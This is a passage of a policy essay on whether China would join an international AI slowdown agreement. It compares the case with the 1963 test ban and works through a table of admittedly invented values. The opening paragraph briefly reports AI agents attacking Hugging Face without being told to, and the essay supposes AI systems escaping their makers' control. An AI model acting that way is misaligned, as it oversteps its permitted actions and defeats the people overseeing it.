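The danger in 1963 came from what governments might do to each other with their nuclear weapons, so a Chinese test mattered mainly because of how China or its neighbours might later behave. An AI, unlike a bomb, can make decisions of its own, so a developer that loses control of it endangers itself and everyone else without meaning to. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was a small example, because nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it.

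This changes how much others gain from a leader's restraint. The sponsors of the 1963 treaty gave up little, but a real slowdown in AI would require the leading companies to hold back their most valuable current work. If American systems are the most likely to escape control, China is safer for every month that American companies wait. It also gains commercially because it can use the time to catch up. A Chinese official who thinks the danger is real should want Amodei's first two steps to succeed even if he rejects the chip controls.

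Catching up would also be worth less than it was in the 1960s. China's first bombs were crude, but they stayed under China's control and made nuclear threats against it less useful. An AI system that its makers cannot control offers no such protection. This argument can persuade only a government that takes the danger seriously, and a government that is behind may suspect that the leading country is exaggerating it.

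The short gap also works in China's favour. China exploded its first bomb nineteen years after the United States, but in AI it is perhaps six months behind. Six months could still be decisive if recursive self-improvement takes off, because the first company to automate its research might pull away from everyone else. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If these applied to both countries, they would remove the main way a lead of months might turn into permanent dominance. As the second-placed state, China arguably needs that limit more than the United States does, and the 1963 treaty offered it nothing comparable.

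This time the leaders are companies, which makes their motives and promises harder to trust. *China Daily* accused them of wanting to slow China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. They do have a commercial interest, because cheap Chinese models are taking their customers, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a self-interested company can still be right about the danger, as Kennedy was right about fallout while he worried about China. A company may also break a voluntary promise when a competitor does, but governments can impose binding rules. Fortune reports that American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026.

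China's 1963 objection fits some of these proposals much better than others. It applies well to Amodei's package, chiefly because of the chip controls. Without them, a slowdown by American companies would help China. The objection applies less to the MIRI draft, which would stop both leading countries and give them equal control, but states outside the council could raise it against both.

### Would China accept the MIRI draft?

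Under the acceptance condition, China would join if the catastrophe it helps to avoid (*r* × *L*), the losses it would face for refusing (*O*) and any compensation (*C*) together outweigh the catching up it would forgo (*F*).

An agreement on advanced AI would depend on China's participation much more than the 1963 test ban did. The test ban's three sponsors kept their treaty without China because a Chinese test did them little harm. If the United States stopped training advanced AI and China did not, American companies would lose their lead in about six months. Washington could therefore credibly threaten to leave the agreement unless China joined, and China's signature would then decide whether there was an agreement.

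All the values in this example are invented. Suppose China puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, about the figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, and expects the agreement to halve it. Then *r* is 5%. The table sets *L* at 1,000, *O* at 10 for the sanctions and tighter controls that China would face outside the agreement, and *C* at 10 for the American chips that China could buy for its monitored facilities. The draft implies this compensation by aiming its export controls mainly at non-members.

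| Situation | *r* × *L* | *O* + *C* | Total | *F* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China sees a 10% risk and expects to catch up | 50 | 20 | 70 | 65 | Joins |
| The same, but Washington still withholds chips from members | 50 | 10 | 60 | 65 | Refuses |
| China sees a 2% risk and expects to catch up | 10 | 20 | 30 | 65 | Refuses |
| China sees a 2% risk and expects to fall further behind | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | Joins |

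With these values, China joins only if it puts the risk above 9%, unless it expects to lose the race. Its beliefs about survival could therefore decide whether it joins, though they probably did not decide its choice in 1963. Evidence that Chinese scientists could check for themselves would do more to persuade Beijing of the danger than another American warning.

In the second row, access to chips decides whether China signs. Export controls give a state a reason to sign only if signing would get them relaxed. If Washington keeps the controls whatever China does, as Amodei proposes, they give China no reason to join. Washington would have to offer to relax them under inspection, which would mean giving up part of the lead they protect.

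The last row resembles Japan's position in 1922, when it accepted a smaller navy. If Chinese chips are falling further behind, *F* may be low and an early agreement would suit China. But Beijing's investment in its own chips suggests that it expects to catch up. Doubts about verification would lower *r*, and they would raise *F* further because China would fear that American companies were training in secret while it stood still.

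The draft would also have to pass the same test in Washington, where *F* is the value of staying ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to stop. In September 2026 Trump put the American *F* very high, saying "Whoever wins AI wins."
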